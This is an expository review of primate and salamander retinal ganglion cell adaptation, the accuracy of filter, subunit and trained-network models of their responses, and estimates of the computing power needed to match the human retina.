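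In the macaque, even the simple midget cells sensitise, firing more after high contrast ends. Earlier studies found that midget cells hardly adapt to contrast, but those studies used gratings fine enough to match the tiny centre of the receptive field. Appleby and Manookin (2019), in *Neural sensitization improves encoding fidelity in the primate retina*, used broader stimuli and found that most midget cells sensitised. A quarter of a second of strong flicker was enough to trigger the effect, which lasted about 0.4 seconds. Parasol and broad thorny cells adapted instead.

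The signal that sensitises a midget cell comes from a region more than half a millimetre across, over ten times the width of the cell's centre. The cell's response to a faint spot therefore depends on what happened far outside that spot a moment earlier. The salamander's pairing of adapting and sensitising cells doesn't carry over neatly, because midget cells have no adapting partner with a similar receptive field.

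### When a spike changes its meaning

The changes described so far alter how strongly a cell responds or which patterns it favours. Some cells also reverse what they signal. In the salamander retina, for example, some cells switch from OFF to ON when the surrounding image shifts. Geffen, de Vries and Meister (2007) studied this switch in *Retinal Ganglion Cells Can Rapidly Change Polarity from Off to On*. They flickered a spot over the centre of each cell's receptive field while stripes around it jumped by one bar width every 0.9 seconds, imitating a rapid eye movement. The preference reversed in 16 per cent of the 248 cells, starting about 80 milliseconds after the jump and lasting about 100 milliseconds.

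Most cells did not reverse, but many shifted in the same direction. Of the 149 cells with input from both ON and OFF bipolar cells, 61 per cent at least doubled their ratio of ON to OFF spikes. A drug that blocks the ON pathway abolished the reversal. Geffen and colleagues then fitted a model that adds the outputs of two LN pathways, one ON and one OFF. The weights in each pathway stayed the same, and only the thresholds changed. The jump briefly lowered the ON threshold and raised the OFF threshold.

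Each pathway combines about 400 milliseconds of past light, much longer than the reversal lasts, so a jump can determine whether a spike signals a brightening or a dimming that happened before the jump. Geffen and colleagues offer an explanation for the switch that they call speculative. When a whole image shifts, every point that gets brighter is matched by one that gets darker, so equal numbers of ON and OFF signals describe the change best. Salamander cells normally send many more OFF signals, but during the switch the two become roughly equal for about 100 milliseconds.

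Natural images can have a similar effect. *Context-dependent selectivity to natural images in the retina* reports that about 14 per cent of mouse cells and 17 per cent of axolotl cells responded more strongly to brightening on top of one natural image and to dimming on top of another.

In the mouse, the average light level can also change what a cell responds to. Rivlin-Etzion and colleagues describe ON alpha cells that behave like the cat's X cells at about 0.5 photons per rod per second and like its Y cells at about 100. Brighter light lowers the resting voltage of the bipolar terminals that excite them, which makes the terminals rectify. Other cells respond only to brightening or only to dimming at one light level and to both at another. Two research groups found this independently, although they disagreed about how many cells do it and at which light levels.

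In the mouse, repeated stimulation in very bright light can reverse a direction-selective cell's preferred direction; in one example, 40 seconds of drifting stripes was enough. Before the stimulation, movement in the null direction produced about four times as much inhibition as excitation. Afterwards, movement in the originally preferred direction produced the strong inhibition. The wiring could hardly have changed so quickly. *On and off signaling pathways in the retina* links the reversal to starburst amacrine cells, which can switch between ON and OFF responses. The reversal may not occur in a living eye, because the experimenters had detached the retina from the tissue behind it that helps rods recover from bright light, so the rods probably stayed saturated.

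### What is left of a cell's label

When these cells adapt, their spikes come to stand for a different feature, so a neuron in the brain that always interpreted the spikes in the same way would sometimes be wrong. Many accounts of vision instead treat each optic nerve fibre as having a fixed label, such as "dimming here" or "upward motion here". The adapting cells keep their shape, genes and spacing, so the change does not cast doubt on the cell types themselves.

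Hosoya and colleagues argued that the brain need not keep track of adaptation, because its job is to extract useful information, not to reconstruct the image. This is persuasive when adaptation changes only the gain, because a weaker response to a familiar pattern still signals that pattern. It is less persuasive when a cell's spikes can mean either brightening or dimming, because the brain would need to know which applies. The brain might learn this from other ganglion cells, since many fire or fall silent when the whole image jumps, and melanopsin cells signal the overall light level, but researchers have not shown that it does. In anaesthetised mice, changes in ON and OFF preference with light level do reach the lateral geniculate nucleus, so they are not fully corrected there.

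A better label would describe the circuit's rule as well as its preferred stimulus. Geffen and colleagues' two-pathway model does this for the switching cells, using fixed weights and a signal from the surroundings that sets the balance between the pathways. This longer description remains accurate when the image jumps.

### Primate receptive fields in natural scenes

The usual explanation for pattern adaptation is efficient coding, the theory that the retina removes redundancy from the image before sending it to the brain. *Panoramic visual statistics shape retina-wide organization of receptive fields* credits the theory with explaining the shapes of receptive fields, their arrangement across the retina and the ratio of ON to OFF cells. The cells Hosoya and colleagues studied also changed in the direction the theory predicts, but the largest change was threefold, whereas a perfectly efficient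 cell would have stopped responding to a fully predictable pattern.

*Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells Between Artificial and Natural Stimuli* (Vystrčilová, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) compared the receptive fields of 172 marmoset ganglion cells under white noise and under natural movies with simulated eye movements. Efficient coding predicts that cells should develop a stronger surround under the movies, to subtract the brightness that neighbouring points share. It also predicts that their centres should grow to average out noise, because movies contain little power in their finest details, where random variation in the number of photons drowns out the signal.

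The team fitted a separate LN model to each cell for each stimulus. All four groups of cells had stronger surrounds under the movies than under the noise, and the OFF midget cells also had larger centres. The centres of the two parasol types and of a mixed group of large OFF cells stayed about the same size, perhaps because they were already large enough. To test whether the differences mattered, the team took the spatial weights from one stimulus, refitted the rest of the model to the other, and compared its predictions with those of a model fitted entirely to that second stimulus. With the transferred weights, the correlation between predicted and real responses was lower by 0.02 to 0.08 for the movies and by 0.08 to 0.20 for the noise.

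Vystrčilová and colleagues then tested whether the stronger surrounds removed redundancy. They passed the movies through each cell's weights and measured how much closer this brought the coarse and fine details to equal strength. Full equality, called whitening, would remove the redundancy between neighbouring points. An artificial filter designed to whiten, with a centre of the same size, achieved 88 per cent of this. The ON parasol cells achieved 10 per cent with weights fitted to movies and 3 per cent with weights fitted to noise, though another passage of the paper gives 13 and 5 per cent. The other three groups produced almost no whitening, even though their surrounds had grown.

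The surround therefore strengthens when the theory predicts it should, but it removes very little redundancy, which is its purpose in the theory. The eye could still remove redundancy in other ways, for example through its small movements or the threshold that a ganglion cell applies to its input.

The cells may also not have adapted at all, because an LN model fitted to a nonlinear cell can give different weights for different stimuli even if the cell hasn't changed. Hosoya and colleagues avoided this problem by testing their cells with the same kind of neutral flicker after both patterns, but the marmoset recordings included no such test. The movies were also 25 per cent dimmer than the noise, but that probably did not cause the stronger surrounds, because dimmer light normally weakens them.

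A separate study of marmoset and mouse retinas, *Nonlinear receptive fields evoke redundant retinal coding of natural scenes*, challenges efficient coding more directly. It found that when a natural shift of gaze lands the eye on a spot with high local contrast, ganglion cells fire together, including cells of different types. In models, these shared responses came from the nonlinear way the cells pool their inputs, the same property that makes a Y cell respond to fine patterns. The responses are redundant, but they also mark where the scene contains fine detail.

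## How well filter models predict ganglion cells

When the weights of an LN model change with the stimulus, as they did for the marmoset cells, a close fit to one recording is weak evidence that the model describes the cell. A model with thousands of adjustable weights will also fit random variation in the recording. Researchers therefore fit the model to part of the data and test its predictions on the rest. The test is harder if the held-back data come from a new kind of stimulus, such as natural movies after a fit to white noise.

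### Scoring a prediction

A ganglion cell's response varies between repeats of the same clip, so even a perfect model could not predict every spike. Experimenters measure this variation by repeating the test clip. They then score the model by the correlation between its predicted firing rate and the recorded one. The correlation is 1 if the two rates rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they are unrelated.

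Suppose a model's prediction correlates at 0.7 with a cell's response to one showing of a clip, and the cell's responses to two showings correlate with each other at 0.8. The model then predicts the cell 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 times as well as another showing does. A squared correlation gives the share of the variance (the ups and downs in the response) that a prediction accounts for. If both correlations are squared, the ratio is 0.49/0.64, or about 0.77. The same model can therefore score 0.7, 0.49, 0.875 or 0.77, depending on which measure is reported.

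Strictly, 0.8 isn't the noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach. The second showing contains noise of its own, whereas a perfect model would predict the response without any noise. If $\sigma_S^2$ is the variance that the stimulus causes and $\sigma_N^2$ is the variance of the noise in each showing, two showings correlate at

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_S^2}{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_N^2}$$

and a perfect model correlates with one showing at $\sqrt{\rho}$. For $\rho = 0.8$ the ceiling is 0.89, which lowers the model's score from 0.875 to 0.78, or 0.61 when squared. The two ways of scoring agree for very reliable cells and drift apart for noisy ones.

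The correction for noise is large for noisy cells. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) reports scores for a model of 36 ganglion cells, tested on a natural scene shown ten times. Correcting for noise raised the median correlation with the average response from 0.42 to 0.60, but raised the highest only from 0.85 to 0.89.

A model's score also depends on the width of the time bins. If a cell fires one burst in a clip of ten 10-millisecond bins, and a model predicts the same burst one bin late, the correlation is −0.11. With 20-millisecond bins, the two bursts may share a bin, which would make the correlation 1. Scores from different laboratories are therefore hard to compare, and the safest comparisons are between models tested on the same recording.

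### Models with a single filter

The generalised linear model (GLM) extends the LN model with a second set of weights for the cell's own recent spikes, so that, for example, a burst can make the next spike less likely. It still reduces the image to one weighted sum.

In 2016 Heitman and colleagues tested GLMs on ON and OFF parasol cells from the macaque, using white noise and photographs of natural scenes moved to imitate the eye's jumps and drifts. The models accurately reproduced responses to white noise but not to natural scenes. Fitting them directly to natural scenes did not solve the problem, and neither did adding a fixed curve before the weighted sum. Adaptation that only changed the weights therefore can't fully explain the failure. Virgili and Marre (2025), in *Retinal processing of natural scenes*, cite this study as evidence that natural stimuli engage mechanisms that a single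 filter does not capture. They think single-filter models work best for stimuli without spatial detail, or for particular cell types.

Other researchers have defended single-filter models. *A Virtual Retina for Studying Population Coding* describes LN models of 492 mouse cells, fitted to white noise and some natural scenes, then tested on other natural scenes and on drifting gratings. It argues that LN models with suitable parameters can describe responses to a broad range of stimuli.

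The choice of cells may explain part of the disagreement. Karamanlis and Gollisch (2021), in *Nonlinear Spatial Integration Underlies the Diversity of Retinal Ganglion Cell Responses*, flashed natural photographs for 200 milliseconds each while recording from several hundred mouse ganglion cells. LN models predicted some cells well and others badly, so the average depends heavily on which cells the electrodes picked up. Because the photographs did not move, the experiment tested only how the cells add up light over space.

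### Adding local contrast or subunits

An LN model gives the same input for a uniform grey patch as for fine stripes with the same average brightness. In *Modeling spatial contrast sensitivity in responses of primate retinal ganglion cells*, Sridhar and colleagues corrected this without working out where a cell's subunits lie. After filtering the movie over time, they calculated two numbers for the receptive field at each moment: the weighted average brightness $I$, as in the LN model, and the local contrast $C$, which is the weighted standard deviation of the brightness. The model's input is

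$$u = I + w\,C$$

and a fixed curve converts $u$ to a firing rate. For a grey patch with pixel values (0, 0, 0, 0), both $I$ and $C$ are 0. For stripes with values (+1, −1, +1, −1), $I$ is still 0 but $C$ is 1, so with $w = 0.5$ the cell gets an input of 0.5. With $w = 0$ the model is an ordinary LN model, so the comparison isolates the effect of contrast.

The team recorded from two marmoset retinas. The table shows the percentage by which the contrast term raised the correlation between predicted and measured firing. Both models are compared with the same recorded response, so the noise ceiling cancels out of these percentages.

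| Cells | Gain on white noise | Gain on natural movie |
|---|---|---|
| OFF midget | 9% | 0% |
| OFF parasol | 8% | 5% |
| ON parasol | 17% | 6% |
| Large OFF (several types pooled) | 41% | 32% |

The gains are smaller on the natural movie, although LN models are supposed to fail on natural scenes. Sridhar and colleagues attribute this to most of the contrast in natural scenes being in coarse features, so that a midget cell's small field rarely contains much contrast, whereas white noise has plenty at that scale. Both models also took their spatial and temporal weights from white noise. If those weights were wrong for the movie, both models' predictions were worse as a result, and the percentages in the table wouldn't show it.

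A model with separate subunits did worse than the contrast model on white noise. The contrast model's correlations were higher by 13 per cent for OFF midget cells, 14 per cent for ON parasol cells and 35 per cent for OFF parasol cells, and almost three times as high for the large OFF cells. This is probably not evidence against subunits, because the subunit model did relatively better on parasol cells that had fired more spikes during fitting, which suggests that it had too little data for its many parameters. The contrast model needs only four parameters beyond the receptive field. Maheswaranathan, Kastner and colleagues (2018), in *Inferring hidden structure in multilayered neural circuits*, used special fitting methods to estimate thousands of parameters from 40 minutes of white noise. Their subunit models predicted ganglion cell spikes 53 per cent better than LN models. So LN models can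 be improved on even for white noise, the stimulus that suits them best.

### When neighbouring cells say the same thing

An average score for single cells does not show whether a model gets the relations between cells right. In *Nonlinear receptive fields evoke redundant retinal coding of natural scenes*, Karamanlis and colleagues tested this with retinas from three marmosets and eight mice. They showed each photograph for one second and moved it along a recorded gaze path. The paths came from marmosets that viewed natural scenes with their heads held still and from freely moving mice.

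Neighbouring ON parasol cells fired together almost as much as the light at their two positions varied together, so the retina had removed hardly any of the similarity between neighbouring points. OFF midget cells removed most of it. OFF parasol and ON midget cells fell in between. To measure how much information two cells share, the team used

$$\text{redundancy} = \frac{I_1 + I_2 - I_{12}}{\min(I_1, I_2)}$$

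where $I_1$ and $I_2$ are the information rates of the cells taken singly and $I_{12}$ is the rate of the pair. If each cell alone carries 10 bits per second and the pair carries 18, the redundancy is 2/10, or 20 per cent. Nearby parasol cells sometimes exceeded that figure under natural videos, whereas all four types had consistently low redundancy under white noise.

The ON parasol cells shared the most firing but were also the most reliable of the four types, so they had the least noise to remove. This weakens the case that shared firing is useful because the brain averages it to reduce noise.

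ON and OFF parasol cells also tended to fire together. Two linear cells with opposite signs would tend to fire at different times, because whatever excites one inhibits the other. High local contrast drove the parasol cells' joint firing even at similar brightness, and LN models could not reproduce the effect. The LN models also predicted too much joint firing overall, because fitting them to white noise had underestimated the surround. Models with a better surround and without subunits corrected the overall amount, but only models with subunits reproduced the effect of local contrast. The team fitted the subunits to responses to gratings and arranged them on a roughly regular grid.

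Karamanlis and colleagues describe the marmoset's OFF midget cells and the mouse's sustained OFF alpha cells, which give a lasting response to dimming, as linear. For these cells, a model with a single filter and a good surround (an LN model) predicts responses to natural videos about as well as a subunit model does. This matters for the human eye because OFF midget cells make up roughly four in ten of its ganglion cells. But a tie between the models does not prove that a cell is linear. The subunit model also failed to beat the LN model for the mouse's transient OFF alpha cells, which respond briefly to dimming, even though their subunits saturate strongly and they were among the cells that fired together most.

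In both marmoset studies, ON parasol cells were more nonlinear than OFF parasol cells. Macaque experiments, including those in *Adaptation in cone photoreceptors contributes to an unexpected insensitivity*, found the opposite. Light level, the amount of surround in the stimulus, or a real difference between the two species could explain the disagreement.

### Adding adaptation

Idrees, Manookin and colleagues (2024), in *Biophysical neural adaptation mechanisms enable artificial neural networks*, put a model of the photoreceptor in front of a network trained to reproduce ganglion cell firing. Each layer of the network applies many filters and rectifies the results. The photoreceptor model consists of six equations for the chemical reactions that follow the absorption of light, and its sensitivity and speed change with recent light.

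The team scored each model by the share of explainable variance it predicted. Explainable variance is the part of the response's variance that remains after subtracting an estimate of the noise. A perfect model scores 100 per cent. A model that always predicts the cell's average rate scores about 0, and one with larger errors can score below 0. The table shows median scores.

| Test | Network alone | Network with photoreceptor stage |
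|---|---|---|
| Natural movie, 57 primate parasol cells | 68% | 81% |
| Noise, ten times dimmer than any light used in training, 37 primate cells | 24% | 54% |
| Noise, 10,000 times dimmer than in training, 55 rat cells | −52% | 54% |

The scores in the first row replace earlier ones of 38 and 49 per cent. Idrees, Manookin and colleagues (2025) explained in *Author Correction* that they had accidentally flipped the images' movement left to right when preparing the models' input. Low scores on natural movies were so familiar that 38 per cent looked ordinary, so other low scores call for some caution.

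The predictions probably improved because of adaptation. When Idrees and colleagues replaced the photoreceptor equations with a fixed linear filter, the score was 73 per cent, not significantly different from the network alone. Extra parameters don't explain the improvement, because the best model with the photoreceptor stage had about 538,000 parameters and the best model without it had about 874,000. However, the models trained on only eight minutes of natural movies, after a longer session of white noise, and the test clip lasted only six seconds.

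In the second row, the same network had scored 84 and 78 per cent at the two light levels used in training. Its filters could not slow down in dimmer light as the real cells did. The photoreceptor stage recovered more than half of the loss. In the rat experiment, the team had to replace the cone settings with rod settings learned from a different rat's retina in dim light. The 54 per cent therefore depends partly on dim-light data, although the rest of the network had trained only in bright light. Idrees and colleagues think that later adaptation, in bipolar, amacrine and ganglion cells, may account for much of what is still missing.

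Raval and colleagues modelled the same early stages in the macaque, but most of their scores are for horizontal cells. Their model, which has adapting cones, a nonlinear cone synapse and nine adjustable parameters, explained more than 90 per cent of the variance in the responses of each of 13 cells to a flickering light whose brightness and contrast kept changing. For natural movies it explained 80 to 90 per cent. Most of the improvement over a linear model came from the cones.

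Raval and colleagues did not test in general how well the model predicts spikes in the optic nerve, but they found two signs that the effects of cone adaptation reach ganglion cells. The receptive fields of ganglion cells shifted towards the dark side of a half-dark disc, and shifted much less when the experimenters adjusted the stimulus to cancel the adaptation they expected in the cones. The surrounds of ON parasol cells also responded to uneven gratings much as the cone model predicted. An LN or subunit model that starts from raw light therefore has to reproduce cone adaptation with parts meant for something else.

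### Trained networks

Networks trained on natural scenes have come closest to the noise ceiling. An LN model filters and rectifies once and a subunit model does so twice, but Virgili and Marre judge that natural movies need at least three such layers. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus, January 22, 2020* (2020), the correlation between the predictions of Baccus's three-layer networks and a cell's response is 85 to 90 per cent as high as the correlation between the cell's own responses on different trials. Maheswaranathan and colleagues reported in 2023 that such networks, though trained only on natural scenes, also reproduce object-motion sensitivity, motion anticipation and the omitted-stimulus response. This is better evidence for the networks than a high average score, because nobody fitted them to these effects. *A chromatic feature detector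 in the retina signals visual context changes* credits work of this kind with explaining how motion reversal, omitted-stimulus responses and switches between OFF and ON arise from simpler computations. However, reproducing a response does not guarantee that a network works as the retina does. Virgili and Marre cite the omitted-stimulus response, for which later experiments in mice pointed to a different mechanism from the one the network had suggested. Newer networks cover more cells in living animals. *The functional organization of retinal input to the mouse superior colliculus* describes one trained on the signals of ganglion cell axons in the mouse midbrain during natural movies, which also predicts responses to artificial stimuli it never trained on.

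### What a good average hides

Baccus gave Open Philanthropy the example of a model that misses a tiger hiding in the bushes. The error might hardly change the model's correlation with the cell's response, but it would matter a great deal to the animal. Suppose a cell fires 100 equal bursts at ordinary things during a long recording and one at the tiger. A model that predicts the 100 perfectly but misses the tiger has a correlation of about 0.995 with the cell. A model that predicts all 101 bursts but gets their sizes wrong at random by about 30 per cent has a correlation of only about 0.96, even though it would be more useful to the animal.

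Natural recordings also cover few conditions. By 2020 Baccus's laboratory had hardly tested dim light or rapid changes between bright and dim light, and Idrees and colleagues later showed that a network's predictions can become much less accurate when the light changes. Testing on a clip with the same mean brightness as the training clip does not reveal this.

Correlations between cells need a separate test. Suppose two cells each fire at a certain moment of a clip in one showing out of ten. They fire together in about one showing out of a hundred if their noise is independent, and in one out of ten if they share all their noise. A model that predicts each cell's rate exactly gets a perfect score in both cases, but the brain receives different signals. This may matter less in daylight, because Karamanlis and colleagues found that correlations from shared noise were small compared with those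 that the video caused. They expect shared noise to matter more in dim light. Models have begun to include it. *Adaptation of retinal discriminability to natural scenes* uses a network that captures both the cells' sensitivity to natural scenes and their noise correlations.

Most of the primate scores come from a few cell types. Sridhar and colleagues, Karamanlis and colleagues, and Idrees and colleagues studied mainly midget and parasol cells, plus one mixed group of large OFF cells. At least 14 of the 19 types that anatomists distinguished in the macaque therefore have no score of their own in these studies. These types are rare, but some respond to a direction of movement or to small moving objects, and a single filter is least likely to describe those. Selecting cells within a type can also raise the scores. Karamanlis and colleagues left out cells whose responses to repeated videos were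 too inconsistent, and Idrees and colleagues chose their 57 parasol cells partly for reliability. This is sensible for comparing two models, but the resulting averages describe cells with relatively consistent responses.

### Solved, in sight or not that close?

Meister (2025), in *The Standard Model of the Retina*, writes that the study of the retina has reached "a remarkable state of completion". His standard model is the rectified subunit model with an optional second term for amacrine cells. In simplified form, the signal of a ganglion cell is

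$$G(t) = \sum_i w_i\, N_i\big(B_i(t)\big) + \sum_k v_k\, M_k\big(A_k(t)\big)$$

where $B_i$ are the filtered signals of bipolar cells, $A_k$ are the signals of amacrine cells, $N_i$ and $M_k$ are fixed curves that usually rectify, and $w_i$ and $v_k$ are weights. Each ganglion cell type has its own filters and weights. Meister tells of a paper on a new retinal effect that went to three reviewers. All three independently replied that the effect was new and worth publishing, and that the standard model already explained it, including some of the numbers.

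This is good evidence that the model has the right components, but weaker evidence that anyone can predict a given cell's responses, because with enough subunits the model can approximate any function of the image over space and time, as Meister notes. Researchers can often adjust such a flexible model to fit an effect that is already known. Meister also writes that researchers rarely use the full equation, and that some conditions call for extra parts, such as gain control before the bipolar cells or synapses that weaken with use.

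In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister, September 24, 2019* (2019), Meister said that models explain about 80 per cent of the variance in ganglion cells' responses to natural scenes. Baccus's correlations of 0.85 to 0.90 are similar, since squaring them gives 72 to 81 per cent of the variance. He told Open Philanthropy that full models of the retina's responses to natural scenes were in sight, and that fairly small networks like his would probably be enough once scaled up to the whole retina.

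Chichilnisky, whose laboratory has recorded about 50 billion spikes from ganglion cells, told Open Philanthropy in the same month that "we are not that close". He pointed to the number of cell types, correlations between cells, and differences between species and individuals. He worried most about the range of possible images, which even his own data may be too few to cover. He too thought that an adequate model was possible and might be in sight. He and Baccus differ less about current models than about the standard they should meet, since Chichilnisky wanted a model to predict every spike in every condition.

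Later results partly support both views. Scores of around 80 per cent have held up for parasol cells at a familiar light level. They collapsed at an unfamiliar one, as Chichilnisky's worry about untested conditions would suggest, but including a long-known photoreceptor mechanism in the model recovered much of the loss, as Meister would expect. Virgili and Marre concluded in 2025 that understanding of natural scenes is still limited, both in what the cells do for the animal and in how well their responses can be predicted.

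Nobody knows how much of the remaining error matters to vision. Chichilnisky said that people might never notice a model's inaccuracies, and that work on artificial retinas could help to find out. Meister thought that the spikes a computer could already calculate would let the brain see, if electrodes could deliver them to the right nerve fibres one by one. Existing implants can't do that, because each electrode excites many fibres at once. A more indirect test is possible now, because *Fixational eye movements enhance the precision of visual information* describes a method for reconstructing natural images from the recorded spikes of primate ganglion cells, using a model of how the cells respond. Errors in that model should matter to the extent that they make the reconstructed images worse.

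## How much computing it takes to match the retina

Models of ganglion cells differ in accuracy and in how much computing they need, which is usually measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). One operation is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers. Published estimates for a whole human retina range from one billion to 100 trillion FLOP/s. Most of this 100,000-fold range comes from differences in what people mean by matching the retina and in how they write the program, and little of it comes from the retina's more surprising computations.

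### Moravec's billion

Moravec made the lowest of these estimates in the mid-1980s, when the computers in his field ran about a million instructions per second. As Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls, he compared the retina's known functions with similar steps in computer vision. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, sets out the sum. Each of the million fibres in the optic nerve reports a difference in light over space or time, which makes a million edge or motion detections per image. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection, and the retina seems to process about ten images per second:

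$$10^6\ \text{fibres} \times 100\ \text{instructions} \times 10\ \text{images per second} = 10^9\ \text{instructions per second}$$

The million fibres are the safest part, because that figure fits the anatomists' counts of human ganglion cells.

The figure of 100 instructions comes from Moravec's experience with robots and is reasonable for a simple filter. A weighted sum over a patch of 7 by 7 pixels takes 49 multiplications and 48 additions. A hundred instructions is more than enough for a midget cell in the fovea, which has one cone in its centre and a small surround, but barely enough for a parasol cell, which pools many cones and whose response also depends on the light over the previous 200 milliseconds or so. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, raises the figure to "a few hundred" instructions but still gives the total as over a billion per second. With 300 instructions,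 the total would be three billion per second.

Moravec's figure of ten images per second is too low. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a study for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, explains that this is roughly the rate at which people stop seeing separate images. Moravec acknowledged that people can detect flicker up to about 50 flashes per second. Ten images per second can't represent anything that alternates more than five times per second, and representing 50 cycles takes at least 100 images. The retina uses this finer timing. The salamander's omitted-stimulus response, for example, follows changes of only 5 milliseconds. Some cells, such as the melanopsin cells that report the overall light level, could manage with less, but 100 steps per second is a safer general figure. It raises Moravec's total to 10 billion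 calculations per second.

The estimate also covers only edges and motion. Carlsmith lists some of what it leaves out: motion anticipation, responses to missing flashes, light adaptation and suppression during saccades.

### Three meanings of "match"

Moravec estimated the computing needed to find edges and motion, which a program can do by any method that works. A robot that has to avoid furniture may need nothing more than such a program.

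A program could instead compute a specified list of features, such as the direction of local movement, a warning that something is approaching, or the current position of a moving target. The computing required then depends on which features are listed and how accurate each one must be. Such a list covers only what researchers have found so far, which in primates is mostly the behaviour of a few common cell types.

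The strictest aim is to reproduce every ganglion cell's spikes for any image, as an implant would have to do to give the brain its usual input. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus* (2020), Baccus expects researchers to accept a model if it matches a cell's responses as closely as those responses match each other when the same image is shown repeatedly, and if it also captures the correlations between cells.

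| Meaning of "match" | Basis of the estimate | Approximate FLOP/s for a human retina |
|---|---|---|
| Detect edges and motion | Moravec's robot vision programs, 10 images per second | 1 billion |
| Deliver a list of features | An object-motion program for cameras, applied to a million outputs 100 times per second | 16 billion for that one feature |
| Reproduce spike trains | Two networks trained on ganglion cells | 10 trillion and 100 trillion |

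The figure in the middle row comes from a calculation explained below. The rows describe different tasks, so the gap between Moravec's estimate and the network estimates doesn't mean that either is wrong.

### What the trained networks cost

Carlsmith based his high estimates on two networks that predict responses to natural scenes. One is a three-layer model of the salamander retina from Baccus's laboratory. *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes* (Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues, 2023) describes it in detail. The network's input is the last 400 milliseconds of a 50-by-50-pixel movie, in 40 frames of 10 milliseconds each. The first two layers each have eight kinds of filter, applied at many positions, and each copy of a filter is one unit. A unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and sets any negative total to zero.

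For one 10-millisecond step, Baccus counts two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, and one more for setting negative totals to zero.

| Layer | Operations per unit | Units | Operations per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, over space and time | 15 × 15 × 40 × 2 + 1 = 18,001 | 36 × 36 × 8 = 10,368 | 187 million |
| Second, over space | 11 × 11 × 8 × 2 + 1 = 1,937 | 26 × 26 × 8 = 5,408 | 10.5 million |
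| Output, one ganglion cell | 26 × 26 × 8 × 2 = 10,816 | 1 | 0.01 million |
| Total | | | 197 million |

At 100 steps per second, this comes to about 20 billion FLOP/s for one small patch, 20 times Moravec's figure for the whole retina. Almost 95 per cent of the computation is in the first layer.

Adding a second ganglion cell to the network takes very little extra computation, because only the output layer grows. The computation per cell therefore depends on how many cells share a network. Baccus's experiments typically record 5 to 15 cells at once, but he could imagine a network serving 676 cells (the number of positions in the second layer) or 2,500 (the number of input pixels).

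| Ganglion cells per network | FLOP/s per cell | FLOP/s for a million cells |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 billion | 2,000 trillion |
| 676 | 30 million | 30 trillion |
| 2,500 | 9 million | 9 trillion |

Carlsmith used the last row, rounded to 10 trillion, and wrote that he had no clear idea how to choose the number. The physical size of the patch offers some guidance. Each pixel is 50 micrometres wide, so the patch covers 6.25 square millimetres, and about 176 patches would cover a human retina. Each network would then model some 5,700 ganglion cells, and the total would fall to about 5 trillion. But pixels that size are far too coarse for human vision. The network would use only about 13 pixels to represent the block of human fovea that Kim and colleagues reconstructed, which contains 313 cones. With one pixel for each of the retina's 4.6 million cones, the total would be about 37 trillion.

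Carlsmith's other estimate comes from a network that Batty and colleagues trained on primate parasol cells in 2017. It is recurrent, meaning its units receive their own previous outputs as well as new input, so it needs no stored stack of frames. It takes in a patch of 31 by 31 pixels and has two layers of 50 units. Each step takes about 100,000 operations and covers 0.83 milliseconds, so the network runs at over 100 million FLOP/s. Carlsmith assumed one network per ganglion cell, which gives 100 trillion FLOP/s for the retina.

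The tenfold difference between the two estimates comes mostly from their different time steps. With steps of 10 milliseconds, the recurrent network would need about 11 million FLOP/s per cell, close to the 9 million for the salamander network with 2,500 cells. But longer steps would blur the timing of its spikes, by an amount that would depend on the cell.

### The same filter at a thirtieth of the cost

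Much of the cost of the salamander network comes from the way its first layer stores and applies its filters. Each unit has a separate weight for every pixel at every moment, 9,000 in all, and uses all of them again at each step. A cheaper kind of filter is separable in space and time, so that its weights are a product of two shorter lists:

$$w(x,\tau) = f(x)\, g(\tau)$$

The computer multiplies the 225 pixels of the newest frame by $f$, adds up the results and stores the total, which takes 450 operations. It then combines the last 40 stored totals using $g$, which takes another 80. The total is about 530 operations per unit, instead of 18,000. A single separable filter has to give the centre and the surround the same time course, but in real cells the two often differ. Two separable filters, one for each, would remove that restriction and take only about 1,060 operations.

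Using one separable filter per unit and 2,500 cells per network lowers the estimate for the retina from 9 trillion to about 1.7 trillion FLOP/s. The output layer then accounts for the largest share, because every ganglion cell has weights on all 5,408 units of the second layer. *Context-dependent selectivity to natural images in the retina* uses a network that splits these weights into a map of positions and a set of preferences among the filters. If all cells of one type shared the same preferences, the eight filters' outputs could be combined once per type, and each cell would then need only one sum over 676 positions. This would lower the estimate to about 0.8 trillion FLOP/s, less than a tenth of the original figure. Nobody has shown that the salamander network would predict as well after these changes, but the calculation shows that its operation count only loosely reflects what the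 retina does.

Even a plain filter can take a lot of computing if it is applied in the most direct way. Chichilnisky's example of an LN model with a colour display had 11,520 weights and 75 frames per second. That works out to about 1.7 million FLOP/s per cell, or 1.7 trillion for a million cells, which is more than the slimmed-down network needs.

There is less room to cut layers and filters from the network. *Deep Learning Models of the Retinal Response to Natural Scenes* (2017) reports that accuracy on new data stopped improving after three layers. Maheswaranathan and colleagues chose eight kinds of filter per layer because that was the smallest number that came near the best score. For single ganglion cells, *Revealing Fine Structures of the Retinal Receptive Field by Deep Learning Networks* (2018) reports that performance levelled off at five filters and that larger networks could be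 highly redundant.

### A middle estimate

Counting the retina's cells and giving each a plausible amount of arithmetic avoids relying on either Moravec's robot programs or the networks' oversized filters. Baccus suggested a similar approach. He thought a model of the whole retina could use one unit per cell, each a linear filter followed by a threshold, and perhaps only one unit for every two or three interneurons, which he estimated at around 10 million. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister* (2019), Meister also favoured simple units, known as point neurons because they ignore a neuron's shape. He thought a model would need at most one per cell, and probably fewer.

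The following figures are an illustration, with round numbers for the connections. Suppose each interneuron takes a weighted sum of 25 inputs (50 operations) and filters the result over 40 time steps (80 operations). Each ganglion cell adds up 100 inputs (200 operations) and has 30 operations to spare for its threshold, gain control and similar adjustments. At 100 steps per second,

$$\big(10^7 \times 130 + 10^6 \times 230\big) \times 100 \approx 1.5 \times 10^{11}\ \text{FLOP/s}$$

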